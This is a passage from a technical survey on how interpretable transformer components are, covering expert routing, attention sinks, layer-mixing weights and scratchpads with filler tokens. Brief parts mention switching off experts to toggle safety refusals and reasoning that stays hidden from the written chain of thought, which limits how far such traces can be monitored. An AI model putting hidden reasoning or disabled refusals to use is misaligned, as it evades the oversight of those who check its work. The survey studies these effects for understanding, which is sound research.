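If s is 2, r is negligible and two tokens are 0.1 apart, their scores differ by at most 0.2. In the four-expert example, the second-highest score leads the third by 1, so both tokens go to the same two experts. If the lead were only 0.1, the same difference could send them to different experts. The proposition limits how much the scores differ, and tokens with similar scores usually, but not always, go to the same experts.

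Wang and colleagues call similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The proposition supports only the claim that it is sufficient. In their plots of five models, tokens with very different hidden states sometimes had similar router scores. This is expected because a router discards most of its input. Mixtral's, for instance, reduces 4,096 numbers to eight scores.

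*Self-Routing* (2026) also supports this account. It describes a model that has no separate learned router and takes its routing scores directly from chosen coordinates of the hidden state. Its experts still end up with recognizable groups of tokens, such as punctuation and numbers, so training can evidently produce this specialization in the hidden states themselves.

Suppose the hidden state of token i is μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξᵢ is specific to token i. If μ adds 3 to the first expert's score and nothing to the others, the first expert will be selected too often. In their second proposition, on load balancing, Wang and colleagues prove for a simplified loss and small scores that when a router is close to perfect balance, μ must change every expert's score by nearly the same amount. Such a change affects neither the ranking of the experts nor their shares, so what the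 tokens have in common ends up having no effect on routing.

The router of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, showed signs of this. A model trained without such a loss did not, although its training differed in other ways too. Wang and colleagues think the result may explain an earlier finding that models use the same experts for every topic when their balancing loss applies to small batches. The tokens in a small batch of legal text probably have their topic in common.

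In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most heavily used experts that together accounted for 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of experts on both by the number on at least one, so two lists of 20 experts with 15 in common would overlap by 60%. The lists for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%, no more than the lists for one model's solutions to different questions. The overlap was much higher when the same model solved the same question repeatedly.

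Routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which problem the solution addressed. Every text was about competition mathematics, so the experiment cannot show that routing ignores broad domains. The same researchers also made a coarser comparison, between pages of mathematics and general web pages. The two kinds of page had different hidden states, and texts with less similar hidden states tended to use less similar experts.

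### One domain or many unrelated features

If very different hidden states can lead to the same expert, an expert may serve several unrelated purposes. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out that text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Their *superposed specialization hypothesis* is that these are mostly unrelated. The alternative, the *domain specialization hypothesis*, is that they belong together, as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures do.

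Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect each expert to handle a collection of unrelated patterns. Patterns that rarely occur together can share weights with little interference, and load balancing within small batches spreads any single domain across experts, as *ST-MoE* had found with languages.

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very long list. People can describe what many of these features mean. For each expert in one layer, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

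An expert with a single domain should have all 20 features in one cluster. Features drawn at random would occupy about 16.6 clusters (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). On average, an expert's features occupied 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller open model. One expert's description combined C and C++ preprocessor directives with spices and herbs.

These figures are hard to reconcile with one narrow domain per expert, but they are also well below what chance would produce, which Lasy and colleagues take as a sign of some common theme. Their test is also strict, because a real domain such as medicine could spread over several of the 50 clusters. A count of 3 or 4 would therefore not have been strong evidence against the domain hypothesis, but a count of 11 is.

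Lasy and colleagues next tested whether a description based on many features could predict routing. They gave a language model an expert's description and 100 passages with certain tokens highlighted, and had it judge for each passage whether the expert had been active there. The expert had been active in 15 of them. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Basis for the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
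|---|---|---|
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages where the expert has the most impact | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp description, from many features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Token lists, the basis of much of the earlier work, did little better than always giving the same answer. The new descriptions were clearly better but still led to many errors. For gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the passages selected using them were correct, and about a third of the passages in which the expert was active were missed. An earlier study reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, but its judge accepted looser matches, and the expert was active in half of the test passages, so always answering "active" would have scored 0.67.

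Tian and colleagues tested whether different experts receive different kinds of hidden state. In six models, the directions occupied by two experts' inputs differed about as much as the directions within a single expert's inputs. The experts were still not interchangeable. When they replaced the selected group of experts with another group of similar workload, the new group's directions typically left 28% more of the token's hidden state unexplained. In three of the models, they also measured what the lower-ranked experts in each selection added. Running these experts improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. So experts can be useful together even though their inputs overlap heavily, and the design goal of giving each expert its own kind of input does not describe well how these models work.

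### Evidence for experts with a definite role

The studies above mostly predict when an expert runs. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) instead changed experts in a trained model and measured the effect on its output. Their model has about 80 million weights and eight layers, each with 1,024 very small experts. Each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and adds one direction to it. The router places experts and tokens in a shared space and selects the four or more experts closest to each token.

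Ternovtsii and Bilak first named the experts by listing the words that each one's output made more likely. One expert's list contained "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another's consisted of European capitals. About 15% of the lists fitted a single category, and 65% were moderately mixed.

They then tested some of the names by intervention. Blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of place words by 23% on relevant prompts, and blocking one expert for time words made time words 34% less likely. Blocking a random expert had no effect. Replacing the geographic expert's output direction with another made place words 46% less likely on relevant prompts and changed nothing on unrelated ones. The geographic expert passed an editing test, the strictest kind described at the start. Blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" did almost nothing,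 because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

Steering had a larger effect. Moving a token's position towards the expert for time words raised the probability of those words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, some of which had nothing to do with time. But the move also changes how close the token is to every other expert in the layer, so the blocking and rewriting experiments are better evidence about single experts. Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router, but finding the right expert then required running example prompts through the model.

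Ternovtsii and Bilak also report that 86% of a token's experts change with context. This figure comes from one word, "bank", in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Each context used four experts, and only one was the same in both. The two contexts therefore used seven different experts in total, and the 86% is the six they did not share. At a later step within the same layer, two of the four experts stayed the same. The example shows that routing can depend on meaning, but not how often it does.

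It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large models. An expert that can only add one direction to the hidden state has little room for several roles, whereas a Mixtral expert contains 14,336 hidden units. Lasy and colleagues cite comparable results from larger models. In one study, a model kept most of its ability to write code after researchers removed half of its experts. In another, switching off a small set of experts reliably turned safety refusals on or off. They answer that such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else. An expert that often processes Spanish may still process mostly other text. That seems right, and it means that an expert's causal role in one subject is compatible with superposed specialization.

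Experts match their names more closely when designers build the roles into training. In *Self-MoE* (2024), the designers specialize each expert for a named domain, and the router mostly selects the matching one, such as the coding expert for coding tasks. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares training with and without a loss that rewards routing by task. When the model was trained on prediction error alone, or with load balancing added, the router spread each task over many experts. With the extra loss, it sent each task mostly to one expert, and accuracy was about the same. As with attention heads and module networks, intermediate supervision brought the component closer to its label.

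### What a routing log can show

A routing log lists the experts that ran for each token. It is an exact record of which experts a layer used for that token, because an expert that the router did not select contributes nothing to the layer's output. That expert may still have influenced the answer by processing an earlier token, whose hidden state then reached the current token through attention.

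If a model routes two tokens differently, their hidden states almost certainly differed, unless the design adds random noise or skips tokens when an expert is full. Identical routing, however, does not imply similar content. An expert that is active in a medical conversation may also be active in every other conversation, so its activity there does not make it a medical expert. Wang and colleagues review several studies that found a small group of experts receiving most of the routing in every domain, which one study named a "standing committee". Only some experts outside the group varied with the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the committee responds to what all hidden states share, such as sentence structure. The studies used short test questions, and Ternovtsii and Bilak point out that the evidence for the committee is only observational, so the contribution of those experts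 remains unclear. Labeling an expert by subject requires at least comparing its activity on that subject with its activity on other text.

Recording routing only while a model reads a prompt can also give a wrong picture of which experts it needs. Wang and colleagues gave a model pairs of related requests, such as explaining one concept in plain or in mathematical language. The model's routing was nearly identical while it read the two requests, but for some pairs it diverged sharply once the model began to write. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, even an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. When Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on answers, so an engineer who had tested only prompts might have removed the other 20 experts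 in the belief that they were unused.

A router may also pass over better experts than the ones it selects. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the selected experts in four models with other combinations that needed the same amount of computation. When the models predicted a token confidently, the router's preferences agreed well with how much each combination helped, but this was not true of the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, where better combinations were available. Yoon and colleagues trace this to training, which scores only the experts that ran and so gives no direct information about the alternatives.

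Some uses of a log need no labels for the experts. Wang and colleagues found that routers were less confident on text with shuffled or reversed tokens, which could help detect unusual inputs. They also cite security research in which the pattern of selected experts leaked information about users' queries. A complete log can reveal enough of a private conversation to need the same protection as the text, even though a single expert's number may reveal little about the topic.

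## Large attention weights with little or different effect, from 2019

The router of a mixture-of-experts model can leave out an expert, but an attention head must always put weight on some tokens, even when it has nothing useful to contribute, because its softmax weights must add up to 1. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so if three tokens all have a score of −5, each gets a weight of one third, just as it would if all three scores were +5.

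It can get around this by putting the weight on a token whose value vector has a very small norm, or length. A weight of 0.9 on a token with a norm of 0.01 contributes 0.009 to the head's output. A weight of 0.1 on a token with a norm of 5 contributes 0.5, about 56 times as much, although a heat map of the weights would make the first token look nine times as important. The full stops in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translation systems worked this way. They were an early example of an *attention sink*, a position that receives much of the attention from many other positions, whatever its content.

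### From separator tokens to the first token

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues examined all 144 of BERT's attention heads. They started from the view that an attention weight has a clear meaning, which is how much a word counts when the network computes the current word's next representation. BERT's input also contains artificial tokens, including a separator at the end of each passage. In 1,000 samples from Wikipedia, more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. With two separators in a sample of 128 tokens, evenly spread attention would have given them 1/64 of the total.

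Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator was a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing, used when a head's function did not apply. They pointed to heads with a recognizable function. In one head, the direct object of a verb attended to that verb 87% of the time, while words that weren't nouns mostly attended to the separator. The separators did not seem to be collecting a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, because they would have had to attend to the whole passage, and more than 90% of their attention went to themselves and each other.

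They checked this with gradients. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's training loss. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes another study that supports this. It measured the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone, which reduced the apparent attention to special tokens.

In large language models, the sink is usually the first token, often an artificial one that marks the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023, found that models reading a long text through a moving window fail badly if the window drops the first tokens. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token received 52% of all attention on ordinary web text and the largest weight in 76% of cases.

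Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token. However, they measured the share of heads in which the start token had an average weight above 0.8, which was 78% of the model's 16,128 heads. The token's share of all the attention could therefore be anywhere from 63% to 96%. In the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions, 46% and 73% of heads passed the same threshold.

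Engineers still have to plan for sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each token attends only to selected blocks of the text. Nearly every token can select the same early block, so the software splits the work on that block across many parts of the processor.

### Removing the token and removing the head

Barbero and colleagues studied one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head made a large change in the first case and almost none in the second. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how a token with so little content can attract so much weight. The first token's key is also short, but it points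 in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which adds a fixed bonus to the first token's score.

Barbero and colleagues think that sinks also help the network as a whole. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' hidden states could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the start token does little mixing. In Gemma 7B, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the other hidden states much more when the start token was missing. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models, which had almost no sinks when the training texts were 128 tokens long and many more when the texts were longer.

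They also trained models with the start token always in first place. When they removed that token, the sink disappeared and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token formed a sink at whatever token came first, and putting a special token there made almost no difference to its loss. The sink therefore depends on a stable position, and the token in that position matters only if training has made the model rely on it.

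Removing the heads has a very different effect from removing the start token. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) switched off single heads in three models. Removing those with large weights on the start token barely changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The two results are compatible because these heads contribute close to nothing while the start token is there, but without it they have to spread their weight over ordinary tokens and so add material the network had learned to keep out.

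The heads still have some use, however. When Sok and colleagues used the same criterion to prune 25% of Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. A head may also be inactive on one kind of text and active on another. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head that Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B. The head was active on computer code but attended to the first token on Wikipedia articles.

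### A proof that softmax can require a sink

Ran-Milo turned this switching on and off into a task simple enough for a proof. Each sequence begins with a start token, followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger mark. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. If the contents are 4, 1 and 7 and the third token carries the trigger, the correct outputs are 0, 0 and 4.

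For a single layer of softmax attention, Ran-Milo proves that as the worst error approaches zero, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position without a trigger, except in an arbitrarily small share of sequences. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some position without a trigger, 20% of the weight goes to an ordinary token. The output there must be zero, so the layer has to shrink that token's value to almost nothing. (In a long sequence, several values could cancel out, but the layer must also handle short sequences, where there are no other values to cancel this one.) But the layer computes a token's value the same way whether or not a trigger follows. If it shrinks both a 4 and a 9 to almost nothing, the output at a later trigger will be nearly the same for both, although the correct averages differ. Ordinary tokens must therefore keep substantial values, so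 at positions without a trigger, the weight has to go to the start token.

*ReLU attention* replaces the softmax by setting each weight to the score divided by the number of positions if the score is positive, and to zero otherwise. If no score is positive, all the weights are zero and so is the output. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU layer that solves the task exactly while putting no weight on the start token. As the theory predicts, the trained models put nearly all the weight on the start token under softmax and almost none under ReLU.

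The result for several layers is weaker because it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers, one head had almost no weight on the start token. The theorems also cover only one artificial task. They show that a sink can be unavoidable, but many sinks in real models may have other causes.

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, argues that softmax is not the root cause of concentrated weights. Similar patterns appeared in several other designs, including Mamba, which carries information forward step by step and has no softmax attention. The concentration was weaker in Mamba, where the largest share averaged 0.23 to 0.31 in the most concentrated layer, against 0.57 to 0.78 in nine transformers. It vanished when Balasubramanian stopped Mamba's gate from responding to the input. These results are compatible with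 Ran-Milo's proof that softmax and an on-off task are enough to produce a sink, because the proof doesn't rule out other causes.

### One attention pattern, two functions

A sink can have a value vector of ordinary length rather than a short one, in which case all the tokens that attend to it receive much the same addition. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call this *broadcast* and distinguish it from the no-op. Both produce the same vertical stripe on an attention map.

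They first show that a no-op sink must have a short value vector. Let a sink s have at least 1 − ε of a head's weight, let the head's output have a length of at most δ, and let no value vector be longer than V. Then

‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + ε·V) / (1 − ε)

The other tokens share at most ε of the weight, so together they can cancel at most ε·V of the sink's contribution. For example, if the sink has 95% of the weight, the output has length at most 0.1, and V is 5, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.37.

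A broadcast sink instead adds vectors that point in nearly the same direction to the tokens that attend to it. If two tokens give weights of 0.9 and 0.8 to a sink with the value vector (2, 1), they receive roughly (1.8, 0.9) and (1.6, 0.8). A table with one such addition per row has a rank of about 1, because every row is roughly a multiple of the sink's value vector. Fesser and colleagues therefore measure the length of the sink's value vector relative to those of other tokens, and the *stable rank* of the additions, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. A short value vector indicates a no-op, and an ordinary length with a stable rank near 1 indicates broadcast.

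Fesser and colleagues tested the distinction on small networks with known tasks. In the no-op task, tokens that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to the sink, whose value vector was 125 times shorter than the others. Setting this vector to zero left the error at 0.019. When they replaced it with an ordinary token's value vector and kept every attention weight the same, the error rose to 0.50. The large weights had originally contributed little because the sink's value vector was so short.

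The broadcast task required a two-layer network to find one token and add a transformed copy of it to all the others. In both layers, more than 90% of the attention went to the correct token. Fesser and colleagues then replaced that token's value vector with one from another sequence. In the second layer, this made the network broadcast the other sequence's content. In the first layer, the swap had little effect, but setting the value vector to zero did great damage, so the network still depended on that layer.

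Fesser and colleagues next looked at vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token, alongside a summary token for the whole image. In three trained models, the summary token was the main sink in early layers, and certain patches were the main sinks in deeper layers. In DINOv2-G, one of the largest, the diagnostics separated the sinks into two groups. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and additions with a rank of about 1. The results below show how much each intervention changed the final representations of the patches.

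| Intervention | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove all attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The first row separates the two kinds of sink. If an experimenter only removed the attention, both kinds would seem important, and a no-op sink could easily be mistaken for a source of information. The second row is a reason not to read too much into the word "broadcast". If a value from another image does nearly as well, most of what the sink distributes is the same for every image, more like a constant that the network adds than a summary of the image. Sinks in other models may carry more. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that sinks can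 hold global information and influence the text a model writes.

### Giving the function a place of its own

Designers can build in a way for an attention head to do nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid gate that depends on the current token, much as an LSTM's output gate scales what leaves a memory cell. When the gate is near 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and compared several kinds of gate.

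| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1053 | 6.03 |
| After attention, separate for each coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| After attention, one per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| After attention, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| After attention, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
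| After attention, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The last row is good evidence for the no-op explanation. A gate that cannot fall below 0.5 cannot switch a head off, and with that gate the sink stayed almost as strong as before. A gate on the value vectors also left much of the sink in place. It depends on the token that supplies the information, not on the token that receives it, so it cannot switch a head off for one recipient and on for another. This gate did shrink the very large activations that usually accompany sinks, which shows that a sink can exist without them.

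The gated model also did better on long texts, scoring 58.8 on a long-context test against the ordinary model's 31.7 after Qiu and colleagues extended both to 128,000 tokens. Removing sinks was not the only reason perplexity improved, because gating the value vectors produced most of the improvement while still leaving 29.7% of the attention on the first token.

A heat map of a gated model's attention weights that leaves out the gates can still mislead as badly as one that leaves out the lengths of the value vectors. The most effective gate had an average value of only 0.116. A weight of 0.9 followed by a gate of 0.05 passes on 4.5% of a value vector.

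*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds that gating weakens a sink without moving it. An inserted end-of-text token became the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of tests without gates and 71% to 99% with them. Gating reduced the attention the token received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4.

Fesser and colleagues trained four versions of a vision transformer and found that gating lowered the number of no-op sinks per image from 0.25 to zero but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. To give the shared information a separate route, they added a *global pathway*, which averages all tokens with learned weights and adds the result to each token, so the information doesn't have to pass through any single position.

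Even with the pathway available, the network went on using attention as before on the artificial broadcast task, with 91% going to one token in the second layer. The shared information moved to the pathway only when the loss penalized attention for adding the same thing to every token, and the largest share of attention then fell to 6%. In the gated vision transformer, the pathway and the penalty together cut broadcast sinks from 3.80 to 0.53 per image. As with concept scores and module outputs, training on the end task alone did not make the network use the component for its intended purpose.

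The version with the fewest broadcast sinks was also the least accurate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. It used the pathway and penalty but no gates, had 0.04 broadcast sinks per image, and reached 54.9% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for the unmodified model. Gates alone reached 61.0%, and gates with the pathway reached 60.6%.

Darcet and colleagues introduced *registers* for vision transformers, which are extra tokens that contain no part of the image and give the network somewhere to put attention and shared information. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers drew most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and the summary token. Most of the new sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group showed signs of broadcast. Registers thus clear the sinks from the image patches, but the registers now serve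 both functions.

A *learnable sink* changes the softmax itself. Sok and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the softmax's denominator. With a constant of 1, three tokens with scores of −5 get weights of about 0.007 each instead of one third, so the head's output is close to zero. The constant acts as an invisible token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If the constant is set by training, a head can learn how easily its output drops close to zero. Qiu and colleagues count changes to the denominator among the methods that have shown promise against sinks. This change lets a head perform a no-op without putting its weight on real tokens, but it can't do the job of a broadcast sink, because an invisible token with a value of zero has nothing to distribute.

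Ran-Milo warns that penalizing sinks without offering an alternative may make the model form them elsewhere. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that read both images and text. When the experimenters removed a sink among the image tokens, its attention went to the sink in the text instead of to the object in question. The answers stayed nearly the same while the attention map changed, which is a problem for software that uses these maps to crop images or discard tokens.

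### Learned weights between layers

Attention can also weight the results of different layers. *Attention Residuals*, a design from 2026, gives each layer a mixture of earlier results with softmax weights, instead of adding every layer's result to the residual stream at full strength. *Block Attention Residuals* saves memory by grouping layers into blocks and mixing one summary per block. The weights can be read during every run, and they seem to show directly which earlier results each layer used.

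Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested that reading on a model with 600 million parameters and 28 layers. The model answered 200 artificial questions, each listing key-value pairs and asking for the value of one key, with four possible answers. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately, and each part has its own weights.

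| Source | Weight in attention parts | Cost of removal | Weight in feed-forward parts | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vectors | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Latest completed block | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Current block | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward parts, the current block had a weight of 0.60, and removing it lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The original token vectors had a weight of only 0.23, but removing them lowered it by 6.38. In natural logarithms, a drop of 1.25 divides the probability by about 3.5, and a drop of 6.38 divides it by about 590. The latest completed block had about 9% of the weight, and removing it had no detectable effect in either part.

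Part of the mismatch arises because the weights in the table are averaged over all layers, at the last token of correctly answered questions. Almost all the effect of the original token vectors was in the feed-forward parts of the first third of the layers, and an average over the whole network does not show this.

For comparison, Javadov loaded an ordinary model of the same size into the same software, which assigned it weights by a fixed formula. The current block received an average weight of 0.84, whatever the question. The software displayed these weights in the same form as the learned ones, although they reflected nothing the model had learned.

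Javadov tested only one trained model on one simple task, where it answered 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The null result for the latest completed block also doesn't show that the block's information was unused, since the sources that took over its weight may have held the same information.

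## Scratchpads and whether their content drives the answer, from 2021

A scratchpad holds text that anyone can read, whereas the components described so far hold numbers that people have to interpret. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues gave the name to the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Later work usually calls such text a *chain of thought* or a reasoning trace. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before each token. Nye and colleagues wanted models to use more computation on harder problems, and to store intermediate results as text that they could look up through attention. The researchers also found the text useful for spotting a model's errors.

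To add 29 and 57, a model with a scratchpad writes 6 with a carry of 1, then 86 with a carry of 0, and finally the answer, 86. Nye and colleagues trained their models on both these steps and the answers, which is called intermediate supervision. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits, while models with one improved with size. A scratchpad also raised accuracy on polynomial evaluation from 31.8% to 50.7%.

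The designers intended the model to get its answer from the written steps. If it does, changing the carry in the example from 1 to 0 should change the answer to 76. But the model can still attend to the original question while it writes the answer, so it can bypass the scratchpad. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory and notes that nothing in the method checks whether one step follows from another. Many later reasoning models also lack the supervision that Nye and colleagues used, because the last stage of their training scores only the final answer.

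A scratchpad may improve a model's accuracy in two ways. Every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it must answer, whatever the token is. The model may also use the content of the tokens. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by removing the content, replacing it with content from another problem, and editing it.

### Extra tokens without content

The simplest way to remove a scratchpad's content is to replace it with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a transformer with 34 million weights to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in each place add up to a number ending in 0. The numbers 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, the model was right 66% of the time, close to chance, when it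 had to answer at once, and 100% of the time with dots between the question and the answer.

The model learned to use the dots only under special training, in which half of the examples showed a written solution listing the sum of every pair. None of these sums depends on another, so the model can work out a different pair at each dot. When trained on dots alone, it reached about 71% accuracy on lists of fourteen, no better than when it answered immediately. Training on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results failed in eight of nine runs.

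Dots can't replace every kind of written working. When a model writes down a result, that result goes back in at the first layer, so every layer can build on it. A dot adds no new information, so a chain of dependent steps still has to fit into the fixed number of layers. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a limit of this kind for parity, the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The proof covers a simplified transformer in which each attention head picks a single position. The number of tokens needed is proportional to the length of the string if the model writes out its steps, but grows faster than any fixed power of the length if it uses dots. For a task like this, the model has to write something informative, although a person might misread it.

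Pfau and colleagues reported that two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler. Many newer models do gain, without any special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models that had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 in front of the answer. This filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the problem. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 improved only on multiplication, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. All these gains were small compared with those from written reasoning.

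In one multiplication test with the model Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues found that the gain from filler tokens remained even when they prevented those tokens from attending to anything before them. The model could not have been working on the question at the filler positions, because those positions had no access to it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may have helped by changing the positions of other tokens or how attention was spread. Filler can also lower accuracy through its associations. Lists of animals or fruit reduced the multiplication accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B to almost zero, because the model stopped using its short answer format and wrote at length.

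Other tasks provide good evidence of hidden computation about the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when the task was to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with DeepSeek rising from 21% to 24% and Kimi from 27% to 36%.

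To find out what the models computed, Brauer and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts a hidden state from a middle layer into word predictions as if the state came from the last layer. On the two-fact questions, the first number (74 for tungsten) was easiest to read at the first few filler tokens and the second (6 for carbon) at later ones. The sum, 80, appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When a model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so the failure was in the addition.

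To test whether the models used such readable numbers, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the keys and values stored at the first question's filler tokens with those from the second. The second question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the first question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On two-fact questions, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of replacing all the filler. Replacing the other 41 positions had little effect.

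Brauer and colleagues then tried to decode the hidden steps without knowing them in advance. They collected the words that the logit lens produced across layers and positions, removed those common to all questions, and gave the top 50 to another language model, which had to guess the intermediate values. For questions that the models had answered correctly, the better of two judges recovered the values in 82% to 94% of cases. Some of this success came from context. When the researchers replaced the two true numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still named both in 39% of DeepSeek's two-fact questions and 28% of Kimi's, presumably because the names of the elements were also in the list. The method has worked on steps that consist of a single number or name, in models with no incentive to hide those steps.

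The same lens showed that when DeepSeek wrote out its solution to the equations, each intermediate value became readable just before the model wrote it down. With filler instead of a written solution, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered at once. This is some evidence that the written steps tracked the computation in this task, but Brauer and colleagues did not edit the written values to see whether the answer would change.

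### Traces from the wrong problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested scratchpads whose content belonged to a different problem. They trained transformers with about 380 million weights, starting from random values, to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. The scratchpad was a record of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell that it might visit, A* computes

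f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. A cell four steps from the start and seven from the goal has a score of 11. The algorithm repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, closes it, and opens its neighbours. The trace lists every opening and closing with its coordinates and costs. Because the rules are exact, a program can check each line, which is impossible for ordinary prose.

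Some models learned from mazes followed by their correct paths, with no trace. Others saw a correct trace before the path. A third group saw a *swapped* trace, taken from another maze with a different start and goal, followed by the correct path for the original maze. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated this with two kinds of training maze, then tested the models on five kinds, using 1,000 mazes of each. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, but drunkard's-walk and random-wall mazes can. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

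| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
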